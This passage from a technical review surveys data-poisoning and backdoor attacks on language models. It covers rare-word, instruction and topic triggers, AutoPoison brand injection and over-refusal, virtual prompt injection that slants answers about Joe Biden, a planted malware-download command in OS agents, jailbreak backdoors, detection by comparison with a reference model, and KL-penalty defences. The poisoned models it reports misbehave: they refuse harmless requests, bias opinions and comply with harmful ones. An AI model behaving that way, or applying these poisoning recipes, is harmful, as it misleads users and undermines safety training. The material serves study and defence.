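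A common phrase works about as well as a rare word as a trigger. In the *AutoBackdoor* comparison, natural phrases had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94% to 96% with 200 poisoned examples. One example is "fast food", which makes the model recommend McDonald's. Users often type that phrase, so the backdoor would fire often in ordinary use, as the attacker presumably intends.

An odd trigger phrase rarely occurs by chance, but the evidence is mixed on whether similar text also activates the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' model nearly always refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger could activate backdoors at high rates. Shen and colleagues planted a trigger of ten repeated characters and found that five were enough to activate the backdoor. Perhaps a fragment of the trigger is closer to what the model learned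 than a different phrase that looks similar to a person. Attackers can make accidental activation less likely by requiring several separate parts. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that spreads trigger words across the prompt and activates the backdoor only when all of them are present.

A long trigger passage is extremely unlikely to appear in a prompt by chance. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that used a Shakespeare-style passage of about 60 to 70 tokens as the trigger, with 20 triggered examples in a training set of 440. Llama-3B-Instruct then complied with 82% of harmful requests that began with the passage and none of those without it. The 1-billion-parameter base model, which had never had safety training, complied with 84% of requests with the passage and 78% without it, so the trigger raised its compliance by only 6 percentage points.

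### Triggers in the wording of an instruction

Before 2023, most attacks on language models put the trigger in the text the model had to process. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) put it in the instruction instead. They left the texts and their correct labels unchanged and rewrote only the accompanying request, such as a question about whether a film review is positive. The main experiments used FLAN-T5, an early instruction-tuned model from Google, and poisoning rates as low as 1%.

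The abstract gives an attack success rate above 90% on four datasets. The rewritten instructions that worked best overall averaged 95.4%, with 99.3% on film reviews, 94.5% on hate speech, 99.1% on question types and 88.5% on emotions in tweets. No other trigger did better on the tweets, so the abstract's claim is slightly too strong for that dataset. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's, so the backdoors rarely changed ordinary answers.

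Rare words inserted into the texts averaged 17.1%, far below their results in *AutoBackdoor*. The labels probably explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues required poisoned examples to have correct labels, and a model can learn that a glowing review is positive without using the trigger. The trigger was more useful for predicting the brand recommendations in *AutoBackdoor*.

Attacks succeeded far more often when the trigger was in the instruction. Rewriting the texts in biblical style gave an average attack success rate of 17.3%, while rewriting the instructions in that style gave 88.1%. Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant sentence about applying for a PhD gave an average of 80.4%. Xu and colleagues conjecture that instruction-tuned models attend more to instructions than to the material that follows. The size of the change also seems to matter, since swapping one word of the instruction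 for a synonym averaged only 12.4%.

These backdoors also transferred to other tasks. Xu and colleagues tested poisoned models on 15 datasets they had not poisoned, covering six types of task, and again found high attack success rates. A model that had learned to answer "Yes" about film reviews could give the same answer when asked whether one sentence follows from another. An instruction written for film reviews also worked when the attackers used it to poison the other three datasets, even the one for sorting questions by type, where it made no sense.

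Transfer shows that the model had learned to give a certain label when it saw certain wording, whatever the task. In tests with encoded or compressed instructions, the first tenth of the trigger could still produce a high attack success rate. A long trigger therefore protects less against accidental firing than its length suggests, because the model may rely on only a small part of it.

### Topics and other broad triggers

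When the trigger is a topic, the model has to recognise what the user is asking about. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of 52,000 instructions so that a model would include an unwanted but harmless line of code when answering questions about the Python programming language. The line appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of responses to Python questions across three models, and in at most 1.5% of responses to questions on comparable topics.

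This test is demanding because a model that had learned a broader topic than intended would fail it. A model in *ToxScreen* failed a similar test. Hughes and colleagues planted a jailbreak trigger made of various phrases referring to Joe Biden, but the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The clean examples contained no such phrases, so nothing in the data distinguished Biden from other presidents. By contrast, the 52,000 instructions in the Python experiment probably included ordinary answers about other programming languages.

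Another attack in the benchmark made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him. Its ASR was 55% to 100%, depending on the model, and its clean ASR was at most 3%. The clean ASR would have been close to zero even if the model had begun to insult other people, because the clean prompts did not mention Musk and the scoring counted only negative remarks about him.

A search for suspicious words would miss some triggers. In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is length rather than wording. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by a set of small strings scattered across a conversation, and others triggered by fine-tuning the model again.

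### Learning the behaviour without the condition

A model can learn the attacker's behaviour without learning when to produce it. The clearest example is an experiment by Li and colleagues on agents that carry out operating-system tasks. The trigger was the phrase "you know" at the end of the user's instruction, and the attacker's behaviour was a command to download malicious software. One training set had 156 poisoned and 156 clean examples. The other had 31 poisoned and 156 clean examples, a poisoning rate of 16.6%.

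| Model | ASR at 50% poisoned | Clean ASR at 50% | ASR at 16.6% poisoned | Clean ASR at 16.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 100% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3B | 100% | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 100% | 85% | 70% | 35% |
| Qwen-4B | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0% |

At the higher rate, every model learned the command, but only Llama-1B reliably limited it to triggered inputs. Llama-3B and Qwen-4B-Instruct issued it on every input, with or without the trigger. All the models still followed the user's instruction on every clean input, so a test of ordinary task performance would not have revealed the problem, though a developer who looked at the commands would have noticed it at once.

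The lower poisoning rate made the backdoors fire less often without the trigger, which Li and colleagues describe as better stealth but a weaker attack. The trigger's average effect, measured as ASR minus clean ASR, barely changed. It was 28 percentage points at the 50% rate and 29 points at the 16.6% rate, with a decrease in two models and an increase in three. Reducing the poison mostly removed the behaviour, and on average did not make the models better at limiting it to prompts with the trigger.

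The one-decision model helps explain some of these results. If a model ignores the trigger, all the inputs form one group, and the share of bad responses in that group is the poisoning rate. Llama-3B's rates of 20% and 15% are both close to the 16.6% that such a model would produce by sampling from its probabilities. Qwen-4B's two rates of 0% are what such a model would produce by always picking the more likely response. These matches could be coincidental, since every rate in the experiment is a multiple of 5%, which suggests small test sets.

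The cause of the failure is uncertain. Equal numbers of poisoned and matching clean examples can't be the whole reason, because Souly and colleagues also used equal numbers and their backdoors stayed contained. However, their training sets also included many ordinary instructions, whereas half of the agents' training data was poisoned. Li and colleagues suspect that training all the weights encouraged the larger models to learn the command as a general habit. They couldn't compare this with training small adapters, because their attempts to plant the backdoor that way failed. But they also trained all the weights to plant their Python backdoor, and it stayed contained in the same three base models.

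The experiment also doesn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples mattered, since both fell together. Thirty-one examples may have been too few for some models. Keeping all 156 poisoned examples and adding more clean ones would have separated the two explanations.

Studies of models' internals also suggest that recognising a trigger and producing the behaviour are partly separate. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger word. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that can be inspected individually. Features that responded to the German trigger were easier to find than features that could control the switch to German, likely because the models had seen much less German than French in pretraining. The researchers describe the trigger as activating mechanisms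 the model already has. If so, fine-tuning mainly has to add a detector for the trigger and connect it to an existing ability.

A backdoored model's trigger detector can leave a trace in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the models. It found no part of the trigger in 16 models whose attacker had hidden the trace. In eight of those, the attacker had hidden the trace with random noise, and the attack success rate was still 100%.

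### Model size

Studies disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable to backdoors. Xu and colleagues found that the two largest of five FLAN-T5 models usually had a higher ASR than the smaller ones for the same number of poisoned examples. They suggest that models better at following instructions also follow poisoned ones more readily. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that also found larger models more susceptible. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), however, a plain trigger worked reliably only in the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters. It worked much less well in larger models, particularly the one with 1.5 billion.

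Model size may have separate effects on learning the behaviour and learning when to show it. In the agent experiment at the 50% rate, only the smallest model's backdoor stayed confined to triggered inputs. The *ToxScreen* attacks that changed the tone of a model's answers did not show this pattern, as clean ASR was 3% or less at every size from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

*ToxScreen* covers the widest range of sizes, but its six models come from four families, and the researchers trained only adapters for the largest. Comparing only the three Llama models avoids the first problem. At 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the strongest jailbreak backdoors had ASRs of 38%, 82% and 40%. For the attack that made models label harmful messages as safe, they were 100%, 15% and 96%. The 8-billion-parameter model was the most vulnerable of the three to jailbreak backdoors but by far the least vulnerable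 to the labelling attack, so a size trend measured for one behaviour does not reliably predict the trend for another.

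## Poisoning without a trigger, and how the two kinds compare

Some attackers, like the Norvale seller in the version without a code word, want to reach every user. Papers apply the label "trigger-free" to three results of such poisoning. The model may learn a behavior that appears on every kind of input, such as mentioning a brand or refusing harmless requests. It may give slanted or poorer answers about one naturally occurring subject and normal answers about everything else. Or it may lose part of its safety training and comply with harmful requests from anyone.

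### Habits that spread over all inputs

AutoPoison, the 2023 attack from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, is the first clear case of poisoning without a trigger in instruction tuning. The attacker has another language model write the poisoned responses, which must be fluent and address their questions. In the content-injection version, the responses mention McDonald's. In the over-refusal version, they refuse harmless requests and give a plausible reason. The instructions are ordinary and chosen at random, so nothing in a question indicates when to show the behaviour.

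The researchers poisoned 1% to 10% of a 52,000-example dataset and used it to fine-tune models from the 2022 OPT family with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on about 15,000 human-written instructions from a separate dataset. Mentions of McDonald's rose with the poisoning rate and were more common in the larger models. One model suggested a McDonald's-themed dinner party, and another put the company first in a list of Sweden's most famous firms. Models poisoned to refuse requests also gave new reasons for declining questions that were not in the training data, such as how aeroplanes fly, and the medium-sized model learned to do this fastest.

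Users would struggle to notice the brand mentions, because the answers still address their questions. The usual quality measures barely changed either. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 2.55 to 2.78 for the largest model when 10% of its training examples promoted the brand. MAUVE, a score for how closely a model's responses resemble good reference answers, stayed at 0.81. A cruder over-refusal attack, which used the same stock apology in every poisoned example, cut the largest model's MAUVE score to 0.59 at a 10% rate, while AutoPoison's varied excuses left it at 0.80. A general quality check can therefore miss a fluent attack even if it catches a clumsy one. A developer who thought to count brand names or refusals, and compared the totals with those of an unpoisoned model, would detect either attack.

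### Slanted answers on one subject

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, confined the poison to a single topic. Their attacker chooses a set of instructions $X_t$, such as all those about Joe Biden, and a hidden instruction $p$, such as an order to describe Biden negatively. The poisoned model $M$ should then behave like this:

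$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training data pair questions on the topic with responses that follow the hidden instruction $p$. The model learns to respond as if $p$ were in the prompt, even though nobody types it when the model is in use.

Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca 7B, a 2023 model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They replaced 1% of these, or 520, with poisoned ones. They also tested AutoPoison with the same poisoning rate and hidden instructions. The table gives the share of responses to on-topic questions that showed the behaviour the attacker wanted.

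| Attacker's behaviour | Unpoisoned | AutoPoison | Virtual prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% |
| Negative about abortion | 10.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% |
| Harmless extra line in Python code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.6% |

The topic attack beat AutoPoison in every comparison, but it had more relevant examples. AutoPoison picked its instructions at random, so few of them can have concerned Biden or called for Python code, and few of its poisoned responses could show the behaviour. The gap probably comes more from the number of relevant examples than from the use of a condition. Training on questions about the topic alone was not enough to produce the behaviour. When the researchers added the same Biden questions with ordinary answers, only 0.5% of the model's responses about him were negative.

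Very few poisoned examples were enough to shift the model's opinion. With 26 poisoned examples (0.05%), 26% of the responses about Biden were negative, and with 52, about 40% were. Using more than 520 did not increase the share further, perhaps because some questions, such as whose vice president he was, can't be answered negatively. The extra line of code began to appear only at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

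Yan and colleagues suggest that a model's view of abortion was hardest to change because its pretraining data discussed the subject so much. AutoPoison's results loosely fit this explanation, since poisoned models mentioned a made-up brand more often than McDonald's.

Like the slant, the loss of quality was concentrated in answers about Biden. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers to general instructions 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the unpoisoned model, but its ratings for answers about Biden were 5.3 and 7.3. The more capable model that wrote the poisoned responses lost about as much quality when it was given the hidden instruction explicitly, so the slant itself probably explains the drop. Averaging the ratings over many subjects would hide this drop. Even a tester who asked about Biden might miss the bias, which Yan and colleagues found hard to identify without consulting other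 sources.

The attack was easier to detect in the training data. ChatGPT rated every example for quality, and discarding the low-scoring ones removed most of the poison in most settings. In four of the seven attacks, including the one on Python code, the behaviour then fell to about the level of the clean model. Asking the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect on its opinions. However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that removing suspicious examples does not always remove trigger-free effects.

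The condition can be a type of task as well as a topic. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones from 20 tasks. The poisoned examples all came from one other task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their responses contained a chosen animal, place, person or year. Across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the average attack success rate (ASR) on poems was 38.8%. The chosen item appeared in only 0.47% of responses to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point.

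Ten examples can do this because the ordinary data contained no poems of that kind. In the one-decision model, the poisoned examples formed their own group, as if they had carried a code word.

The models could also learn a rule broader than the examples. When the attacker's target was any year within a set range, ten poisoned examples contained seven distinct years, but the models produced 39 on average. With names of people, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Among the four fixed targets, the words that are more frequent on the web ("birds" and "1997") were easier to plant than "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson". This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar subjects are easier to poison, but the four targets differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

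### When a subject counts as a trigger

Researchers classify these attacks in opposite ways. Yan and colleagues call theirs a backdoor in their paper's title, but say in a footnote that "targeted poisoning" is the stricter term, because the condition is part of the user's request rather than an addition to it. They class AutoPoison as "indiscriminate" poisoning. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats virtual prompt injection as a leading example of a "semantically-triggered" backdoor, while *Lethe* lists the same attack as "triggerless" but describes it as linked to a trigger topic. *PoisonForge* calls its task-based version trigger-free.

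The disagreement is about what "trigger" means. The topic of Joe Biden is a trigger if the word covers any feature of the input on which the behaviour depends, but not if it means a signal that somebody plants in the input, because people ask about Biden for their own reasons. An attack called BadLingual, which the survey by Li and colleagues describes, shows how much the two meanings can differ. It targets the language of the conversation, so that people who write in German, for example, get biased or wrong answers while everyone else gets normal ones. The behaviour depends entirely on the language, but German speakers do nothing unusual to set it off.

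Treating a trigger as a condition is useful for studying learning and measurement, because a topic divides the training data into groups much as a code word does, and a tester can compare ASR on the topic with ASR off it. For instance, Yan and colleagues' Python attack put the extra line into only 3.0% of answers about Java. Treating a trigger as a planted signal is useful for studying exposure, because an attack without one doesn't require the attacker to be present when the model is in use, and its victims are ordinary users.

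When poisoning has no trigger, filtering odd words out of the input doesn't help. But defenders only need to ask about the right subject to elicit the poisoned behavior, without having to guess a secret string.

A developer who doesn't know which subject to test can look for it by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tried this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method first ranks 141 tasks by how far the two models' next-token probabilities differ, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It then samples responses from both models on the top three tasks and looks for wording that recurs in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and never appears in the original's.

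The procedure identified the right task for 56 of the 108 models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had succeeded at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

Neither distance from the original model nor recurring wording was a reliable sign of poisoning on its own. The poisoned task ranked first by distance in only 12 of the 108 models, because harmless fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour more on other tasks. When the researchers gave the second step the right task but had it use recurring wording without the comparison with the original model, it caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also raised 96 false alarms in 430 tests on clean ones. With the comparison, it caught 64 and raised no false alarms.

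The method also depends on a good list of tasks. When the researchers deleted the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. In a smaller test, it gave correct reports for 8 of 12 models when the harmless training data was spread over 20 tasks, but for at most 2 when the data was spread over 40 or 100.

These audits also found more leakage than the averages in *PoisonForge* would indicate. In 23 of the 108 models, the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of responses on some task other than the intended one. The difference may be partly because the two studies used overlapping but different sets of attacks, and some of the audited models were trained on up to 50 poisoned examples. An average over many tasks can also hide leakage into a neighbouring task.

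### General loss of safe behaviour

Training a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers can undo its refusals in general, as in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. Refusals to very different requests start with the same few words, so a change learned from some requests carries over to others. Li and colleagues' term "safety alignment drift" covers both this and drift towards refusing harmless requests, so AutoPoison's over-refusal attack belongs under two of the three headings. Training on examples that are bad in one narrow way can also lead to much broader misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment.

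The data need not look harmful. The survey by Li and colleagues reports work by Xie and colleagues in which two rounds of fine-tuning on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs undid the safety training of ten models about as thoroughly as openly harmful data did. According to the survey, the first round overfitted the model, which left it unusually sensitive to further changes. The second round removed its association between harmful requests and refusal, although it still had the knowledge to answer them. That attacker controlled both rounds of training through a fine-tuning service. An attacker who could only add ten examples to another developer's dataset could not rely on getting the same result.

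This kind of damage is hard to see in the data, but a developer can easily detect it by comparing how often the model complies with a standard set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The requests don't need to include a secret phrase or unusual topic. Because a routine safety test would expose untriggered poisoning, attackers who want harmful answers have good reason to use a trigger.

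### Three attacks in one study

In May 2026, Li and colleagues reproduced AutoPoison, virtual prompt injection and BackdoorUnalign, the attack with the long Shakespeare-style passage, on the same three base models. The first two used the 52,000 Alpaca examples, and BackdoorUnalign used only 440 examples. The last column gives the rate when the topic or passage was absent.

| Attack and behaviour | Poisoning rate | Llama-1B | Llama-3B | Qwen-4B | Condition absent |
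|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPoison: mentions McDonald's | 10% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 6.2% | does not apply |
| AutoPoison: refuses harmless requests | 10% | 27.0% | 26.6% | 24.4% | does not apply |
| Topic: extra line in Python answers | 1% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 1.0% to 1.5% |
| Topic: positive about Joe Biden (the aim was negative) | 1% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Long passage: complies with harmful requests | 4.5% | 84% | 96% | 64% | 78%, 10% and 0% |

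BackdoorUnalign also worked on Qwen-4B-Instruct, which already had safety training. That model complied with 56% of harmful requests when the trigger passage was present and none without it. Across all the models tested, compliance when the passage was present ranged from 56% to 96%. Li and colleagues conclude that steering a model under a condition is more effective than making it insert content everywhere. The contrast is even larger in the number of poisoned examples, which was about 5,200 for AutoPoison, 520 for the topic attacks and 20 for the long passage.

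The gap is in the direction the one-decision model predicts, but its size means little because much more than the trigger varied. The attacker's goal alone had a large effect. In the same model, with the same poisoning rate and training method, AutoPoison's refusals were three and a half to seven times as common as its brand mentions. If the model treats all questions alike, a 10% poisoning rate should produce either behaviour in about 10% of sampled responses. Refusals were more common than that, and brand mentions were less common, perhaps because a hamburger chain is irrelevant to many questions. A refusal depends mostly on its first few words, which may make it easier to learn, but ordinary models also refuse some requests, and the study lists no refusal rate for an unpoisoned model.

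The test inputs also differed. AutoPoison was tested on 500 random instructions, while the topic attacks were tested only on questions about their own topic. The long passage was tested on 50 harmful requests, and any response without a refusal word such as "sorry" or "cannot" counted as a success, so useless text could count too.

The 70% in the Biden result makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. The attackers wanted negative opinions, but none of the three models gave any, so Li and colleagues reported the share of positive responses instead. They describe the result as a significant increase in the wrong direction. They suspect this happened because GPT-5.1, which wrote the poisoned responses and judged the results, differed in its leanings or standards from the older models in the original experiment.

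The attack may also have barely changed the model's opinion of Biden. In the test by Yan and colleagues, unpoisoned Alpaca was positive about him in 82.5% of its responses, and the newer study gives no unpoisoned rate for comparison. The near-zero rates on other topics don't rule this out if the judge was scoring opinions of Biden, since those responses would rarely mention him. The Python attack doesn't have this problem, because an unpoisoned model would be very unlikely to add that line.

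Training methods also differed. AutoPoison and the topic attacks changed all the model's weights, while BackdoorUnalign trained a small adapter on a compressed model. That choice can matter as much as the trigger. In *PoisonForge*, the average ASR was 43.1% with adapters and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* attributes the gap to adapters confining learning to a small space in which the poison has more influence. But the learning rate may explain some of the gap, because the adapter runs used one ten times as high, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate greatly reduced the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed.

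The financial-advice experiment by Clarke and colleagues is better evidence that a trigger reduces the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Adding a trigger sharply raised the misaligned share, even though the numbers of risky and ordinary examples stayed the same. The figures don't show how many more untriggered examples would have had the same effect.

A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more affected answers, either. An attack that works on 70% of Python questions affects fewer answers than a brand attack that works on 6% of all questions, unless at least about 9% of all questions are about Python.

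## How matching a reference model limits what poison can teach

Poisoning makes certain responses far more probable than they were before fine-tuning, whether or not it uses a trigger. A reference-matching loss penalises that change. Its effect on an attack depends on how the change is measured and which inputs it is measured on.

### Penalties on outputs and on internal activations

The most common penalty compares the two models' output probabilities. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the frozen reference model, $L(\theta)$ the ordinary cross-entropy loss and $T$ the total number of response tokens in the training set. The loss with a KL penalty is

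$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\big)$$

The dots stand for every possible next token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain supervised fine-tuning. Some papers reverse the order of the two distributions, which changes the results considerably.

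At each training step, the program runs the same batch through both models. To predict each token of the training response, both models take the instruction and the preceding response tokens as input, so neither has to generate text. The program compares their next-token probabilities across the whole vocabulary, adds the penalty to the cross-entropy and updates only the model in training.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, estimate that matching a reference model during fine-tuning takes 1.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. They count the forward pass, which produces the predictions, and the backward pass, which produces the gradient, as equal amounts of work, so adding the reference's forward pass raises the total from two units to three. In full fine-tuning, the reference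 also requires a second copy of the model in memory. Training only a small adapter avoids the second copy, because switching the adapter off restores the reference model. The reference still needs its own forward pass, since the adapter changes the input to every later layer.

The other kind of penalty compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text:

$$L_{\text{act}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2^2$$

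Here $h_\theta$ is a list of activations from the model in training, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the same list from the reference, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2024) designed this penalty to stop models from forgetting concepts during fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested both penalties on language models. They compared activations at every token position but only at every fifth layer, to save memory.

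The two penalties can give different measures of how much a model has changed. A large change in activations leaves the output the same if it is in directions that don't affect later layers. A small change in a direction that strongly affects the output can turn a refusal into a compliant answer. The activation formula therefore gives no simple prediction of how often a poisoned model will misbehave, and in tests by Kaczér and colleagues this penalty had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. The KL penalty acts directly on the output probabilities, so its effect is easier to work out.

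### A new target for each token

Take one position in a training response, where the next token is $y$. The loss there, including the penalty, is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y) + \lambda\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = -\sum_a \big(\mathbf{1}[a=y] + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)\log\pi_\theta(a) + \text{constant}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=y]$ is 1 for the training token and 0 for every other token. The constant involves only the frozen reference, so it has no effect on training. *Speaker Adaptation for End-to-End CTC Models* (2019) drops the same term from its loss for a speech recogniser. What remains is ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by $1+\lambda$, with a different target:

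$$q(a) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[a=y] + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{1+\lambda}$$

Plain fine-tuning trains the model to give the training token $y$ a probability of 1. The penalty changes the target to a blend of that token and the reference model's prediction.

The result comes from speech recognition, where Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013) showed in *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that adding the KL term is equivalent to changing the target. They wanted to adapt a large network on little data without ruining it. Falavigna, Matassoni and colleagues (2017) used the same blended target in *DNN Adaptation by Automatic Quality Estimation of ASR Hypotheses*, with weight $\alpha = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the original model. They expected a larger $\alpha$ to suit small datasets and unreliable transcripts.

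Falavigna and colleagues tried adjusting $\alpha$ for each sentence according to the predicted quality of its transcript. This had a limited effect, and most of their improvement came from leaving out the sentences with poor predicted transcripts. Poisoned examples also have unreliable labels, but they all train the model toward the same behavior, whereas the bad labels in this experiment were accidental mistakes. The result is still a reason to filter suspicious data even when the loss has a penalty.

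### The one-decision model with a penalty

The same reasoning applies to the one-decision model. Let $\rho$ again be the share of bad responses among training inputs that look alike to the model, and let $r$ be the probability that the reference model gives a bad response. The average loss is

$$\ell_\lambda(p) = -\rho\log p-(1-\rho)\log(1-p)+\lambda\left[r\log\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-p}\right]$$

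and its derivative is

$$\ell_\lambda'(p) = -\frac{\rho+\lambda r}{p}+\frac{(1-\rho)+\lambda(1-r)}{1-p}$$

The two numerators add up to $1+\lambda$, so the derivative is zero at

$$p = \frac{\rho+\lambda r}{1+\lambda}$$

In the coffee example, $\rho$ was 1 with the code word and 0.1 without it. If the reference model almost never recommends Norvale, $r$ is close to zero and a fully trained assistant recommends it with these probabilities:

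| $\lambda$ | With the code word ($\rho = 1$) | Without a code word ($\rho = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for a real model. The penalty divides both attacks' success by $1+\lambda$, so the attack with the code word stays ten times as successful as the one without it. More exactly, the penalty divides the change from the reference model by $1+\lambda$, since $p - r = (\rho - r)/(1+\lambda)$.

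The penalty has the same effect as adding $\lambda$ extra examples for every real one, each with the same prompt and a response sampled from the reference model. Against the triggered attack, the penalty supplies examples that the dataset lacked, in which someone asks about coffee, uses the code word and gets ordinary advice.

The KL penalty applies to every training example, including the poisoned ones, so an attacker can't overwhelm it by adding more of them. Riemer and colleagues interpret the penalty as a prior belief that the original model is best. A prior's influence normally shrinks as data accumulates, but this prior strengthens as the dataset grows. In the one-decision model, no amount of poison can raise the bad response's probability above $(1+\lambda r)/(1+\lambda)$.

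A triggered attack is already at that ceiling, but an attacker without a trigger can partly compensate by adding more poisoned examples. With $\lambda = 1$, the seller without a code word would need $\rho = 0.2$ to get back to a 10% success rate, which takes about 113 poisoned examples instead of 50 alongside the same 450 ordinary coffee questions. With $\lambda = 10$, the success rate would be only 9% even if every coffee question in the dataset were poisoned.

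These probabilities assume that the assistant samples its responses. If it always picks the more likely response instead, the triggered attack works every time when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below about 1 and fails above that.

### The order of the KL divergence

The speech-recognition papers put the reference model first in the divergence, while Riemer and colleagues put the fine-tuned model first. Kaczér and colleagues don't specify the order in their formula. The order hardly matters for small changes, because in the one-decision model both versions are close to $(p-r)^2/\big(2r(1-r)\big)$. But the two penalties behave very differently for a large change such as a backdoor.

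With the fine-tuned model first and $\rho = 1$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda\, p\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{r}{1-r}\right]=1$$

This equation has no simple solution, but a computer can solve it numerically. If the reference gives the bad response a probability of $r = 0.001$, the results for triggered inputs are:

| $\lambda$ | Reference model first | Fine-tuned model first |
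|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

When the reference model comes first in the divergence, the penalty grows without limit as the probability of the normal response approaches zero, so even a weak penalty keeps the probability of the bad response noticeably below 1. How rare the bad response was initially makes almost no difference to this limit.

With the fine-tuned model first, the penalty can't exceed $\log(1/r)$, which is about 6.9 here. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it adds at most 0.69 to the loss, too little to prevent the backdoor. At $\lambda = 1$, it is much stronger than the version with the reference first, and the advantage grows as the bad response gets rarer under the reference model. If $r$ fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the fine-tuned model's probability of giving the bad response would fall from 0.18 to 0.09, while it would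 stay at 0.50 with the other version.

Putting the fine-tuned model first also changes the code word's advantage but doesn't remove it. For the attack without a code word ($\rho = 0.1$), the corresponding probabilities are about 0.07, 0.02 and 0.006. The code word makes the attack about 14 times as likely to succeed at $\lambda = 0.1$, 8 times at $\lambda = 1$ and 5 times at $\lambda = 10$.

### What real training adds

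These calculations describe a model trained to convergence, but fine-tuning usually stops earlier. At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. When the reference is the first argument of the KL divergence, training on a poisoned token $y$ raises its logit with strength $1-p_y$, and the penalty lowers it with strength $\lambda(p_y - r_y)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the token's probability has risen from near zero to 0.5, these strengths are 0.5 and 0.05. The penalty therefore limits where training ends up more than it slows the start, and Qi and colleagues needed only six steps to undo most of a model's refusals.

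The penalty's effect can also compound across the tokens of a response. Suppose the attacker wants a fixed string of five tokens, such as part of a command, and the reference model gives each token a very low probability even after the ones before it. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the chance of sampling the whole string is $0.91^5$, or about 62%. At $\lambda = 1$, it is about 3%. Compounding helps little when only the opening is unlikely, as with compliant answers to harmful requests, so the KL penalty may protect less against jailbreaks than against unusual strings.

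A network also uses the same weights for all its inputs, so suppressing one response can affect others. This may help explain why measured effects can be larger than the one-decision model's predictions. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on insecure code, a judge rated 52% of its answers to new coding tasks as misaligned, up from 3% before training. With those rates and $\lambda = 0.1$, the one-decision model predicts 44% to 47%, depending on the order of the divergence, but the measured rate was 26%.

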